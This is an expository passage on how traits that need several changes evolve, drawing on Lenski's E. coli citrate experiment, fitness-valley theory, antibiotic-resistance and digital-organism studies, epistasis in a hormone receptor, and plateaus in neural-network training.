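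Researchers cannot easily identify the potentiating mutations by replaying the bacteria's evolution, because so few replays produce citrate use. They had to edit genes one at a time and measure the effects. Digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete, make it practical to repeat evolution many times from many points in a lineage. The computer scientists Austin Ferguson and Charles Ofria used replays of this kind to look for mutations that made a form of learning more likely to evolve later.

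### A mutation that helped and later did harm

Quandt and colleagues studied *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. Bacteria growing on glucose excrete acetate as a by-product, then eat it after the glucose is gone. Eating the acetate requires more activity from the enzyme. A one-letter mutation in *gltA*, first detectable at generation 25,000, made the enzyme much less sensitive to a molecule that normally slows it down.

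The mutation probably spread because it helped the bacteria use acetate. Quandt and colleagues compared two strains from generation 25,000 that carried it with copies that had the original gene restored. Under the experiment's normal conditions, the mutation raised fitness by about 3.5 per cent in one strain and had no detectable effect in the other. With extra acetate, it helped both. The mutation hindered growth on acetate in the founding strain, so this benefit depended on earlier mutations too.

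This had nothing to do with eating citrate from outside the cell, but it changed the effect of the *citT* duplication. In the earliest known citrate user, the duplication was roughly neutral or slightly helpful. When the researchers restored the original *gltA* in that strain, the duplication became highly harmful and caused a long delay before growth began. Without the *gltA* mutation, selection would almost certainly have eliminated the new citrate users before any *dctA* mutation could rescue them.

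Once the bacteria could use citrate fully, the same *gltA* mutation slowed their growth. A cell that takes in plenty of citrate has little need to make its own. In a model of the bacterium's chemistry, the best rate for the enzyme that makes citrate was about 30 per cent higher on acetate than on glucose, and zero on citrate alone. At least eight further mutations in or near *gltA* each reached 5 per cent or more of the population, and by generation 38,000 one had spread to the whole population. The three later mutations that Quandt and colleagues examined closely all reduced the enzyme's activity, either by impairing the enzyme or by making the cell produce less of it.

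The enzyme first became more active, which allowed the innovation to survive its weak early form. Its activity later fell below the founding strain's level. Someone who compared only the founder with the late citrate users would miss the early increase and naturally infer that the enzyme's activity had fallen steadily.

### When the first step was worth taking

If potentiation simply built up over time, the *citT* mutation should have been useless in the founding strain and steadily more valuable in later ones. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues tested this in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (2018) by putting a single active copy of *citT* into strains from different periods. They grew each altered strain together with a matching control to see which left more descendants.

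The mutation raised fitness by about 2.2 per cent in the genetic background where it evolved. In the founding strain the gain was about 1 per cent, which is close to the smallest difference the method can detect. But the mutation reduced fitness in 11 of the 23 other strains tested, by more than 20 per cent in five of them. In two of the worst-affected strains, it greatly lengthened the delay before cells started growing after each transfer.

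Many of the harmed strains belonged to side branches. To estimate the effect along the line that led to citrate use, Leon and colleagues grouped related strains with similar results.

| Strains near the line to citrate use | Estimated effect of an active *citT* on fitness | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and early strains | +1.7% | 0.0 to +3.3% |
| Generations 10,000 to 20,000 | −5.4% | −7.2 to −3.6% |
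| Generations 25,000 to 27,000 | +0.4% | −1.3 to +2.0% |
| From generation 29,000 | +2.4% | +1.4 to +3.4% |

Evolution therefore closed off the route to citrate use before reopening it. Leon and colleagues suspect that the route was closed by a mutation in *nadR*, a gene that affects the balance of chemical reactions in the cell. The *gltA* mutation and another that improved growth on acetate arose around the time the harm disappeared. These mutations are only candidate causes, because others occurred in the same periods.

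Much of what looked like potentiation was therefore repair. The early and late benefits are also too similar for the data to distinguish clearly. If an active *citT* was already slightly useful at the start, something else must explain why the founding strain took so long to evolve citrate use. Leon and colleagues attribute the delay to competition from beneficial mutations that were easier to acquire.

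Suppose that one mutant doubles 1 per cent faster than the rest of the population and another doubles 10 per cent faster. While the rest double 100 times, which takes about 15 days in the experiment, the first mutant doubles 101 times and the second 110 times. The second has then multiplied 2^9, or 512, times as much as the first. If each started as a single cell in a population of 500 million, the slower mutant would need roughly 2,900 generations to become common, and the faster one only 290. The bacteria cannot combine mutations from different lineages, so the faster mutant eliminates the slower one as it spreads.

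Early in the experiment, many mutations could improve growth on glucose, some by a large amount. Leon and colleagues used the population's measured improvement and number of mutations to estimate how large a benefit a mutation needed to succeed at each stage. Even at generation 5,000, an active *citT* was average at best among the available improvements. The large gains on glucose gradually ran out. By generation 29,000, the same small benefit was among the best available, and a lineage with it could survive long enough to acquire the *dctA* mutation.

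This account relies on a model for the sizes of the competing gains, but it fits the frozen samples. In those samples, citrate users rose to 19 per cent before competition nearly eliminated them, even though large gains had already become scarce.

### The dispute over contingency

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli*, challenged the idea that the trait needed a special history. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as its main food, and within 12 to 100 generations it evolved the ability to use citrate through the same class of mutation as in Lenski's experiment. They concluded that the trait's rarity was "an artifact of the experimental conditions, not a unique evolutionary event" (quoted on the biology blog Sandwalk, 2016).

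The microbiologists John Roth and Sophie Maisnier-Patin agreed, and blamed intermittent selection. Cells easily gain extra copies of a gene but also easily lose them. In Lenski's flasks, citrate is most valuable after the glucose runs out, and then the daily transfer supplies fresh glucose. Cells with extra copies of *citT* might become more common for part of the day and less common for the rest. Minnich and Hovde report that when their group transferred cells weekly instead of daily, citrate users evolved after one or two transfers.

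Blount and Lenski defended their interpretation on Lenski's blog. Leon and colleagues later answered more fully, arguing that starvation changes what selection favours. A cell that can grow even slightly on citrate outcompetes cells that cannot grow at all. A slow start on glucose no longer matters, and mutations that improve glucose use stop competing with the citrate trait. The trait can therefore evolve quickly under starvation and still depend on earlier mutations under daily transfers.

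That answer explains the difference in speed, but it doesn't fit all of Lenski's evidence. Leon and colleagues expect starvation on citrate to hide the effects of earlier mutations completely. But two of the three replay experiments used plates with no glucose, and late strains still did better on them. One of those two gave the clearest statistical result of the three. Some of the potentiating mutations may help cells use citrate itself, as the tests with many copies of *citT* also suggest.

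*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) raises a different objection. Lenski's founding strain belongs to a type of *E. coli* called B, which has a broken *dcuS* gene because five DNA letters are missing. In K-12, another common laboratory type, *dcuS* works and switches on *dctA* whenever there is succinate outside the cell. K-12 therefore needs only an active *citT*, while B also needs the *dctA* mutation. Minnich and Hovde think that if Lenski had started with K-12, citrate users would probably have taken over all twelve flasks quickly.

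The broken gene is a concrete reason for delay, but the prediction about K-12 goes further than the evidence. The fast results came from direct selection on citrate or from weekly transfers, whereas Lenski's cultures were transferred daily, which made the trait's first step nearly worthless.

They also argue that the odds of the mutations explain the waiting time without any special history. They estimate a chance of about 1 in 100,000 for a mutation that activates *citT* and 1 in a billion or less for the one in *dctA*. Multiplying these gives a chance of roughly 1 in 100 trillion for both, and they say that about 100 trillion cells had lived by generation 33,000. That cell count looks too high. A population that grows to 500 million cells a day produces about 2.5 trillion in 33,000 generations, and twelve such populations produce about 30 trillion. At their odds, we would expect about 0.3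 double mutants across all the flasks, which is compatible with the one success.

However, multiplying the odds assumes the two mutations had to occur in the same cell at once. They actually occurred one after the other, with the *citT* duplication present by generation 31,500 and the *dctA* mutation by about 33,000. The chance of getting both therefore depends heavily on how many descendants the first mutant leaves, which depends on whether its other genes make the duplication helpful or harmful. The calculation also doesn't explain why late strains did better in the replays.

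Taylor's news report in The Scientist, *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, described the 2016 debate as more about semantics than science. The debate is partly about the word "contingency", which, as *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* points out, can mean an unlikely event, or an event that depends on an earlier one and may be quite likely once that has happened. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is not inherently unlikely. The replays and the *gltA* experiments showed that, in Lenski's flask, it depended on earlier events. The *dcuS* finding also supports contingency in this second sense, because a deletion that a strain already carried in 1988 is part of its history.

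### Three causes of a long delay

At least three different things delayed citrate use, and each responds to a different experiment.

Citrate use was delayed partly because other changes it required were missing. The founding strain lacked a working *dcuS*, so it needed a change to *dctA* before it could use citrate fully. By generation 10,000, its descendants also needed something to make an active *citT* tolerable again. When a missing change causes a delay, supplying that change should shorten the wait, even if the environment stays the same. The *gltA* experiment tested this in reverse. Removing a change made the next step harmful.

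Competition from easier gains is a separate cause of delay, because it can block a step that is already possible and useful. This competition should weaken as the easier gains run out, even if the genes behind the trait do not change further. An observer would then see a long period of steady progress at something else, followed by the new ability. In Lenski's population, fitness on glucose rose fastest during the early generations, when citrate use had little chance of spreading.

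The third cause of the delay was weak selection for the trait. The flask contained far more citrate than glucose, but under daily transfers a poor citrate user gained almost nothing from its ability. Increasing the trait's benefit should shorten this kind of delay without any prior change to the organism, and weekly transfers and citrate-only food seem to have done so. If an ability appears within days of such an increase, the organism was already close to having it.

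The other eleven populations help separate these causes. Their improvement on glucose has slowed similarly, so competition should have faded for them too, and they receive the same surplus of citrate every day. Yet Leon and colleagues reported that none had evolved citrate use after more than 60,000 generations, nearly twice as long as the successful population took, and Minnich and Hovde reported in 2025 that none had done so since. All twelve populations acquired mutations in *nadR*, the gene suspected of making an active *citT* harmful. The eleven may therefore still lack mutations that would make the first step beneficial, and the small benefit of that step gives them little help.

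## When a new trait needs several changes at once

Lenski's bacteria needed changes to both *citT* and *dctA* to grow fully on citrate, but they could acquire the changes one at a time because the first was slightly useful by itself, at least in some strains. If the first had been useless or harmful, the bacteria could have taken far longer to acquire both. Population geneticists have calculated how much longer, and experiments on other traits give some idea of how often this problem arises.

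### Epistasis and fitness valleys

Suppose an organism can acquire two mutations, A and B. The table shows its fitness relative to the original type in three invented cases, which differ in their epistasis (how each mutation's effect depends on the other).

| Mutations present | No epistasis | Sign epistasis | Fitness valley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A only | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.99 |
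| B only | 1.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Both | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Without epistasis, B adds 0.05 to fitness whether or not A is present. In the middle column, B is harmful alone but helpful alongside A. Biologists call this sign epistasis because the mutation's effect changes sign. Selection can still build the double mutant if A comes first. In the last column, A and B are both harmful alone, so the first step on every route to the double mutant lowers fitness. This is called a fitness valley. If the single mutants were exactly as fit as the original, it would be a plateau.

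Crossing a valley or plateau takes coordinated change, in which several mutations must arise together because selection favours none of them alone. Sign epistasis by itself doesn't require this. It is hard to tell from the finished organism whether coordinated change was needed, since the organism does best with both mutations either way.

### How long a population waits

In *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009) calculated the expected time for a population whose members do not exchange DNA to cross such a valley. The population has N individuals, and each mutation arises with probability μ per individual per generation. Single mutants have fitness 1 − δ, and double mutants have fitness 1 + s.

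A new single mutant's lineage usually dies out within a few generations. If the mutation is neutral, though, the lineage has roughly a 1 in T chance of lasting T generations, and by then it typically has about T members. That gives the second mutation about T² chances to occur. Each chance produces a double mutant with probability μ, and the double mutant escapes early loss with probability of about s. Success becomes likely once T²μs reaches 1, which happens when T is 1/√(μs). The chance that any one single mutant leads to success is therefore about √(μs). Since Nμ single mutants arise per generation, the expected wait for a neutral first mutation is

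1 / (Nμ√(μs)) generations.

If the first mutation is clearly harmful, selection keeps its lineage from growing much beyond 1/δ members. The chance of success falls to μs/δ, and the wait becomes

δ / (Nμ²s) generations.

The first mutation does not have to spread through the population in either case. Its lineage stays rare, and the second mutation occurs before the lineage dies out. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling.

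For example, take a population of 10 million in which each of two mutations occurs at a rate of 1 in 100 million and having both gives a 10 per cent benefit.

| Effect of the first mutation alone | Chance that one single mutant leads to success | Expected wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 1% | 1 in 10 million | 100 million |
| None | 1 in 32,000 | 320,000 |
| Gains 1% | 1 in 100 | A little over 2,000 |

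In the last row, about 1,000 generations pass before a single mutant arises that escapes early loss. Its descendants then take roughly another 1,150 generations to become numerous enough to produce the second mutation. At six or seven generations a day, the pace in Lenski's flasks, the three waits would be about 40,000 years, 130 years and less than one year.

If both mutations had to occur in the same individual in the same generation, the wait would be 10 billion generations. If the first can occur earlier, the wait is a hundred times shorter even when that mutation is harmful on its own, and about 30,000 times shorter when it is neutral. So the changes rarely have to arise literally at once, and the wait depends heavily on what the first mutation does alone. Even a very slight harm matters. In this example, a disadvantage of 0.01 per cent, too small for most experiments to detect, more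 than triples the neutral wait, to about 1.1 million generations.

Each additional harmful stage lengthens the wait far more than an additional neutral one does. If the trait needs three mutations instead of two, the wait rises to about 18 million generations when both intermediate stages are neutral, but to 100 trillion when each reduces fitness by 1 per cent.

The formulas apply only to a certain range of population sizes. In the example, in a population of fewer than about 32,000 individuals, a neutral first mutation usually drifts through the whole population before the second occurs, and the wait is around 100 million generations. Above 100 million individuals, new single mutants arise in nearly every generation and a different formula applies. A population of a billion would cross the plateau in about 12,500 generations. Weissman and colleagues checked their results against simulations,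 with 500 runs for each setting. The two agreed closely except near the boundary at 1/μ individuals, where the predictions were accurate only to within about 30 per cent.

A more serious limit of the basic theory is that it assumes only one particular sequence of mutations can produce the new trait. If any of 100 different second mutations would work, the wait is 100 times shorter when the first mutation is harmful and 10 times shorter when it is neutral. The number of possible pairs is also very large. A bacterium with 4.6 million DNA letters has about 14 million possible one-letter changes, but about 95 trillion pairs of them. Weissman and colleagues therefore argue that large populations may cross valleys routinely, even when single helpful mutations are available, and they cite a study of influenza's surface protein as an apparent example. But they acknowledge that nobody knows what share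 of pairs would be helpful.

Ochs and Desai (2015) found in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* that the chance of crossing a valley instead of taking an uphill route does not always rise with population size. Bitbol and Schwab (2014) showed in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes* that splitting a population into groups can speed up crossing if each group is small enough for the intermediate genotype to take it over by drift.

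### What recombination changes

Recombination can unite mutations A and B from different individuals, but it can also separate them when a double mutant mates with an ordinary individual. Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) found in *The Rate of Fitness-Valley Crossing in Sexual Populations* that the balance depends on whether the chance of separation per generation is smaller or larger than the double mutant's advantage, s.

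A little recombination shortens the wait, and the best rate is around half of s. In one simulated population of 100 million, where each single mutation reduced fitness by 0.005 per cent, this rate made the wait about 20 times shorter than with no recombination, while frequent recombination made it about 200 times longer. When the single mutants are neutral, frequent recombination makes little difference, because its two effects roughly cancel.

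Frequent recombination practically prevents the double mutant from spreading in a large population if the single mutants are clearly harmful. It breaks up double mutants so quickly that selection can favour A and B only after drift has made both fairly common, despite selection against them. The natural logarithm of the wait in generations is then roughly Nδ²/s. In the example where single mutants have a 1 per cent disadvantage, this is 10,000, so the number of generations would have more than 4,000 digits. A larger population makes this wait longer, but makes it shorter in asexual organisms.

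Genes on different chromosomes separate half the time, which is far too often for any plausible selective advantage s to keep a beneficial combination together. Large sexual populations are therefore very unlikely to acquire a trait that needs two mutations on different chromosomes that are each harmful alone. If such a population has a complex trait, the trait probably evolved through useful or neutral steps.

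### Few routes to antibiotic resistance, but no valley

The theory doesn't predict how often real traits lie beyond valleys. To find out, biologists can make every intermediate and measure how well it works. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006) did this in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, using an enzyme that lets bacteria destroy penicillin. Five mutations together make the enzyme highly effective against cefotaxime, a newer antibiotic. The researchers built all 32 combinations of the five and measured how much cefotaxime it took to stop the bacteria growing. The amount rose from 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations to 4,100 with all five.

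Five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but every step raised resistance in only 18 of them. Weinreich and colleagues estimated how often evolution would follow each of those 18. If mutations with larger benefits are more likely to spread, two orders would account for half of all outcomes.

Two of the mutations, G238S and M182T, show why the order matters. G238S helps the enzyme break down cefotaxime but makes it less stable and more likely to clump. M182T makes the enzyme more stable but slightly less active.

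| Mutations present | Cefotaxime needed to stop growth (micrograms per millilitre) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.088 |
| M182T only | 0.063 |
| G238S only | 1.4 |
| Both | 32 |

M182T gave no benefit by itself, and any harm was too small to confirm statistically. After G238S, it raised resistance 23-fold.

From each of the 31 incomplete combinations, at least one further mutation raised resistance, so selection could always continue to the complete combination. Epistasis closed 102 of the possible orders but did not require any two mutations to arise together.

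Weinreich and colleagues chose the five mutations for their large combined effect, and four of them change parts of the enzyme that matter in resistant infections. Mutations that had already succeeded in bacteria infecting patients were more likely than most to be reachable one step at a time, so this trait isn't a random example.

### A complex function built from simpler ones

Digital organisms let researchers trace every mutation behind a much more complicated ability. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues started each population with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions that could copy themselves but do nothing else useful. Programs gained extra processing time for performing any of nine logical operations on strings of 32 ones and zeros. The hardest operation, EQU, marks the positions at which two strings match. It multiplied a program's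 processing time by 32, while the simpler operations multiplied it by 2 to 16.

EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine operations earned rewards. It evolved in none of 50 when only EQU earned a reward, even though those populations tried about 75 per cent more genotypes on average. No particular simpler operation was essential. Lenski and colleagues tested 36 schemes that left out the reward for one or two simpler operations, and EQU evolved at least once under every scheme and in 34 per cent of populations overall.

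In one successful population, the first program that could perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them destroyed the ability. The ancestor had lacked 27 of those 35, but 26 of the 27 were already in place when a single mutation completed the function. Of the 35 instructions, 22 also contributed to simpler operations. Someone who studied only the finished program might conclude that all 27 changes had to happen together.

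The 35 instructions were co-requirements, since EQU needed all of them, but most of the changes behind them were not coordinated.

Some populations did cross a short fitness valley. In the one that Lenski and colleagues traced, the mutation just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, and only two programs carried it. One of their descendants then gained EQU. EQU disappeared when the researchers reversed the harmful mutation, so that mutation had been necessary. The same was true in two of the other 22 successful populations. Across all 23, the final step was a single mutation in 19 cases and a double mutation in four, but every lineage had already had at least 50 earlier steps. The rare, coordinated part was therefore small compared with the changes that had accumulated before it.

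Valleys were also unusually easy to cross in this experiment, because a given replacement of one instruction by another arose about once in 10,000 copies, compared with once in 100 million in the worked example. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had biased the experiment by rewarding simpler operations, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediates. That is a fair defence of the theory, but they chose the rewards, so the results don't show how often such intermediates occur in nature.

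### A route that opened as the host evolved

The value of an intermediate can also change while a trait is evolving. Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. When researchers grew the virus and bacteria together, the virus evolved to use a different surface protein, OmpF, in 24 of 96 populations. This required four mutations in the viral gene *J*. According to *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation* (2012), selection favoured earlier mutations because they improved infection through LamB, and later mutations built on these to let the virus use OmpF.

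Meanwhile, the bacteria evolved resistance by making less LamB. Burmeister, Lenski and Meyer (2016) studied six viral intermediates in *Host coevolution alters the adaptive landscape of a virus* and found that selection for four of them became stronger after the host evolved resistance. Because they studied only six, it remained unclear whether the host's evolution was necessary.

Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022), in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*, combined ten *J* mutations and measured the fitness of 580 viral genotypes on the original host and 131 on a resistant one. In computer simulations based on these measurements, the virus gained the new ability more often when the host switched from original to resistant partway through than when it stayed the same. The increase was statistically clear for seven of the nine switching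 times they tried.

They also reconstructed the virus's history in one of the original populations. The first mutation helped the virus on the original host but harmed it on the resistant one, while the next helped only on the resistant host. Either host alone would have blocked one of these steps. The improved virus strengthened selection for resistant bacteria, so the change in hosts was not simply luck. In competition experiments, resistance had no clear advantage against the original virus but a large one against its descendants.

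Gupta and colleagues then reran the evolution. The virus gained the new ability in 3 of 12 populations that began with the original host, and in none of 12 that began with a resistant host. That difference alone is weak evidence, since all three successes would fall in the original-host group about one time in nine even if the host made no difference. In a more convincing experiment, viruses that started one or two mutations short of the new ability gained it in 16 of 24 populations on the resistant host. Host resistance therefore favored the last mutations needed for the new ability, although it hindered the earlier ones.

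These results show that measuring intermediates in only one environment can mislead. On the resistant host, the virus appears to face a fitness valley, but it took its first step before that host became common. To show that a trait needed several changes at once, researchers have to know what each mutation did under the conditions in which it arose.

### How epistasis can bring new functions closer

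The antibiotic study compared all the direct routes between one starting point and one end point. *Intermolecular epistasis shaped the function and evolution of an ancient transcription factor* (Anderson, McKeown and Thornton, 2015) did the same for an ancient hormone receptor. The receptor is a transcription factor, a protein that controls genes by attaching to particular DNA sequences. Its preferred sequence changed about 500 million years ago. Anderson and colleagues tested the combinations of changes in both the protein and the DNA, and found only a handful of routes that avoided intermediates that worked poorly.

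This kind of comparison tends to make epistasis look like an obstacle. If every mutation between two chosen end points helped regardless of the others, all the routes between them would be open, so epistasis can only close some of them. The comparison leaves out routes to other end points. It also takes for granted that the two chosen end points work, although they may work only because of epistasis.

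Metzger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor*, examined many more variants of the same receptor. Proteins are chains built from 20 standard amino acids, so four positions in the part of the receptor that touches DNA can hold 20^4, or 160,000, combinations. Researchers in the same laboratory had already put every combination into yeast and measured how strongly each one activated a gene attached to either the old or the new DNA sequence.

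Metzger and colleagues fitted a model that scores each protein by adding up separate effects. An amino acid's own effect is the average score of all variants that have it at a given position, minus the overall average. A pairwise effect is what two amino acids contribute together beyond their own effects. For example, if two amino acids each add 1 to the score on average, but variants with both average 5 above the mean, the pairwise effect is 3. A third-order effect is what three amino acids contribute together beyond their own and pairwise effects.

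The individual effects of amino acids explained more than half of the variance in scores, interactions between pairs explained most of the rest, and three-way interactions explained only 2 per cent. Pairwise interactions were the main influence on which DNA sequence a protein preferred. All 1,520 possible replacements of one amino acid by another at a given position showed sign epistasis, meaning that each raised the score in some variants and lowered it in others.

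To see what epistasis did for evolution, Metzger and colleagues compared the full model with one that allowed only the amino acids' own effects.

| | With epistasis | Without epistasis |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that strongly activate a gene | 1,603 | 1,080 |
| Kinds of single replacement that can switch the preferred DNA sequence | 85 | 3 |

With epistasis, 1,600 of the 1,603 working variants formed a single network, in which a series of one-letter DNA mutations could turn any variant into any other, with every variant along the way still working. In simulated evolution, epistasis shortened the average route to the new DNA preference for 80 per cent of the starting variants.

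With epistasis, an amino acid's effect on which DNA sequence a protein prefers depends on the protein's other amino acids. One replacement can therefore break a combination that suited the old sequence and complete one that suits the new sequence. Without epistasis, each amino acid pushes the preference the same way in every variant, so changing the preference usually takes several replacements. Epistasis makes similar proteins more likely to have different functions, so a small genetic change can have a sudden, qualitative effect even when no two mutations have to arise together.

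The receptor's actual history fits both studies. Three amino acids changed at these positions, and because of epistasis, only one of the six possible orders kept the protein working throughout. But according to the model, neither the original protein nor its descendant would have worked well without pairwise epistasis.

The study tested only four sites, all in one protein and all in direct contact with DNA. Four sites form six pairs and four trios, but 100 sites form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 trios, so third-order effects could matter more across a whole protein. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but know of no structural reason to expect it. They also left fourth-order effects out of the model because they could not distinguish those effects from measurement error.

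The 2 per cent figure can also mislead because it covers all 160,000 variants, most of which don't work at all, whereas evolution depends on the rare variants near a change in function. Third-order effects were necessary for about half of the mutations that switched the preferred DNA sequence, although they were rarely enough by themselves. The proteins in the analysis also already carried 11 changes from the receptor's history that help it bind DNA more tightly, and without them the network of working variants might be smaller or more broken up. Finally, activating a gene in yeast is much simpler than keeping an animal alive, which involves many genes.

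### Traits that never evolved

Traits that did evolve are a biased sample, because traits that could be reached only through much less fit intermediates will mostly be missing. The survey of 160,000 proteins partly avoids this bias by including variants that may never have occurred in nature, but it covers only one small part of one protein. The evidence therefore supports the view that successful innovations seldom needed many coordinated changes, but we can infer much less from it about how many possible innovations would need them.

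*Game changing mutation*, a theoretical paper, disputes even the narrower view. It claims that successful adaptations are more likely to require combinations of individually harmful mutations than a series of helpful ones. None of the experiments described here found that pattern. The antibiotic enzyme could evolve through a series of mutations that each helped, and only three of the 23 successful digital populations are known to have needed a harmful mutation just before the final step.

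The theory predicts that coordinated change is most plausible when it involves two or three mutations with nearly neutral intermediates, in a very large population with little recombination, such as bacteria or viruses. A claim that a trait needed ten harmful changes together would require extraordinary evidence, because each additional change that reduces fitness by 1 per cent multiplies the wait in the worked example by a million.

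## When a network ability needs several parts at once

Gradient descent adjusts every weight at once, so it can strengthen all the parts of an ability together while each is still too weak to be useful. Needing several parts at once can still cause a long plateau followed by a jump, but the jump does not usually depend on a lucky coincidence.

### A product of weights

Suppose that a network's output is the product of K weights, and that the correct output is 1. Every weight is a co-requirement, because the output is zero if any one of them is zero. All the weights start at the same small value e, and they stay equal as they grow. If a is their shared value, the output is a^K. Let the loss be half the squared error, (1 − a^K)²/2. The slope of the loss with respect to one weight depends on the error and on the product of the other K − 1 weights, so each weight grows at the rate

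a^(K−1)(1 − a^K)

While a is small, the second factor is close to 1, so the growth rate depends mainly on the first. With two weights, the rate is proportional to a, so the weights grow exponentially and take about ln(1/e) units of time to leave the plateau. With three, the rate is proportional to a², and leaving the plateau takes about 1/e units. The table gives the results for e = 0.01, with time measured as the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate.

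| Weights multiplied | Output reaches 10% | Output reaches 50% | Output reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 98.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| 4 | 4,998.6 | 4,999.7 | 5,000.4 |

The climb from 10 to 90 per cent takes about two units of time in every row, and extra weights only delay its start.

The weights grow throughout the wait, and as each one grows, the others grow faster, so the wait ends without any improbable event. With three weights, each has doubled by time 50, but the output has only risen from one millionth to eight millionths. This progress is hidden because no practical test of the output would detect it.

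Two runs with identical starting weights would jump at the same moment, whereas two identical populations could wait very different lengths of time for a rare double mutation. But with three weights, starting at 0.02 instead of 0.01 halves the wait. This sensitivity to starting weights may partly explain why Baherwani and colleagues' training runs learned the same task at such different times.

The gradient vanishes only if the weights start at exactly zero. In that case, changing one weight alone has no effect, like a single mutation on a fitness plateau. Engineers avoid this by starting networks with small random weights.

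A gene usually can't be 1 per cent present, and even if it could, the benefit might be too small for selection to act on. Doubling one of the three weights at the start raises the output by only a millionth. If that were the gain in fitness, drift would overwhelm it in any population much smaller than a million. The gain is still positive, though, so an ability can require several parts without having a fitness valley in front of it. A real valley would stop gradient descent too, because training would weaken any part that made the loss worse when slightly strengthened.

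The waiting times in this example also apply to more realistic networks. In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) studied networks in which the first r layers start with small weights of size ε and the rest start at ordinary size. The time to leave the first plateau does not depend on ε when r is 1, grows as ln(1/ε) when r is 2, and grows as 1/ε^(r−2) when r is 3 or more. The total number of layers changes only the constant factor, so a very deep network with just one small layer would have no long plateau of this kind. The proof assumes that the correct answer is linearly correlated with the inputs from the start, and a stronger correlation shortens the wait in proportion.

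### One plateau after another

When all the weights in the example are zero, the network is at a saddle, a point where the loss landscape is level but falls away in some directions. A network that starts near a saddle stays there for a while and then leaves quickly. It may then approach another saddle, where it has learned one part of the task and barely begun the next. Researchers call this pattern saddle-to-saddle learning.

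*Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reviews an exact solution for a network that learns many features, each through its own product of two weights. Each feature is learned along an S-shaped curve, and features more strongly correlated with the correct answer are learned sooner. Suppose one feature has a signal five times as strong as another, and all the weights start at 0.01. When the stronger feature is 90 per cent learned, at time 5.7, the weaker one is only 0.1 per cent learned, and it does not reach 50 per cent until time 23. The loss therefore falls, stays nearly flat and falls again. If each feature instead had a single weight that started at zero, the weaker one would be 37 per cent learned when the stronger reached 90 per cent.

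Several features can also arrive in the same jump. Rawal and DeWeese proved that when a network has a single output, all the features in their model leave the first saddle together, in fixed proportions. This happens because the features contribute to one growing signal, and none of them depends on the others. Abilities that appear at the same time therefore don't necessarily depend on each other.

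### Staircases and leaps

In the examples so far, the network only had to strengthen the right parts. Usually it must also find out which of its inputs matter. Suppose it has d inputs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the correct answer depends on only two of them, x1 and x2. Compare two possible targets:

| x1 | x2 | x1x2 | x1 + x1x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
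| −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

When the target is x1x2, neither input helps predict it alone, because the target is +1 half the time and −1 half the time whatever the value of either input. When the target is x1 + x1x2, it averages +1 when x1 is +1 and −1 when x1 is −1, so the network can learn to use x1 first. Input x2 is still useless alone, but once part of the network responds to x1, adding a little sensitivity to x2 improves the predictions.

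*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) gives a general condition for this kind of learning. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new variable. For example, x1 + x1x2 has the property, but x1x2 alone does not because its only term adds two variables at once. Wide two-layer networks can learn nearly all targets with the property from a number of examples proportional to d, and cannot learn any others at that rate.

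*SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023), a later paper by the same three researchers, addresses how much longer the other targets take. It defines a target's leap, L, as the largest number of new variables that any single term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The researchers conjecture that, ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of training steps grows as d^(L−1) if L is at least 2, and as d if L is 1. By this formula, x1x2 and x1 + x1x2 both take roughly d steps, so they differ by at most a logarithmic factor. A large gap first appears with three variables, where the product x1x2x3 takes about d² steps and the staircase x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3 takes about d.

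The gap widens quickly with more variables. The next table uses six relevant inputs out of 100, and leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| The product of all six | 6 | d⁵, or 10 billion |
| The product of three, plus the product of all six | 3 | d², or 10,000 |
| A full staircase from one variable to six | 1 | d, or 100 |

All three targets include the product of all six variables. The intermediate terms make that product easier to find because the network can learn them on the way, much as rewards for simpler operations allowed Lenski and Ofria's digital organisms to evolve EQU.

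The figure of d^(L−1) steps fits the product-of-weights example. A network with d inputs typically starts with a weight of about 1/√d on each, so for a product of three or more variables, the example implies a wait of about d^((L−2)/2) units of time. This kind of training estimates the gradient from one random data point at a time, and the estimate is so noisy that each step can be only about d^(−L/2) long. Dividing the wait by the step length gives d^(L−1) steps. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from noise, which also limits selection when a benefit is small.

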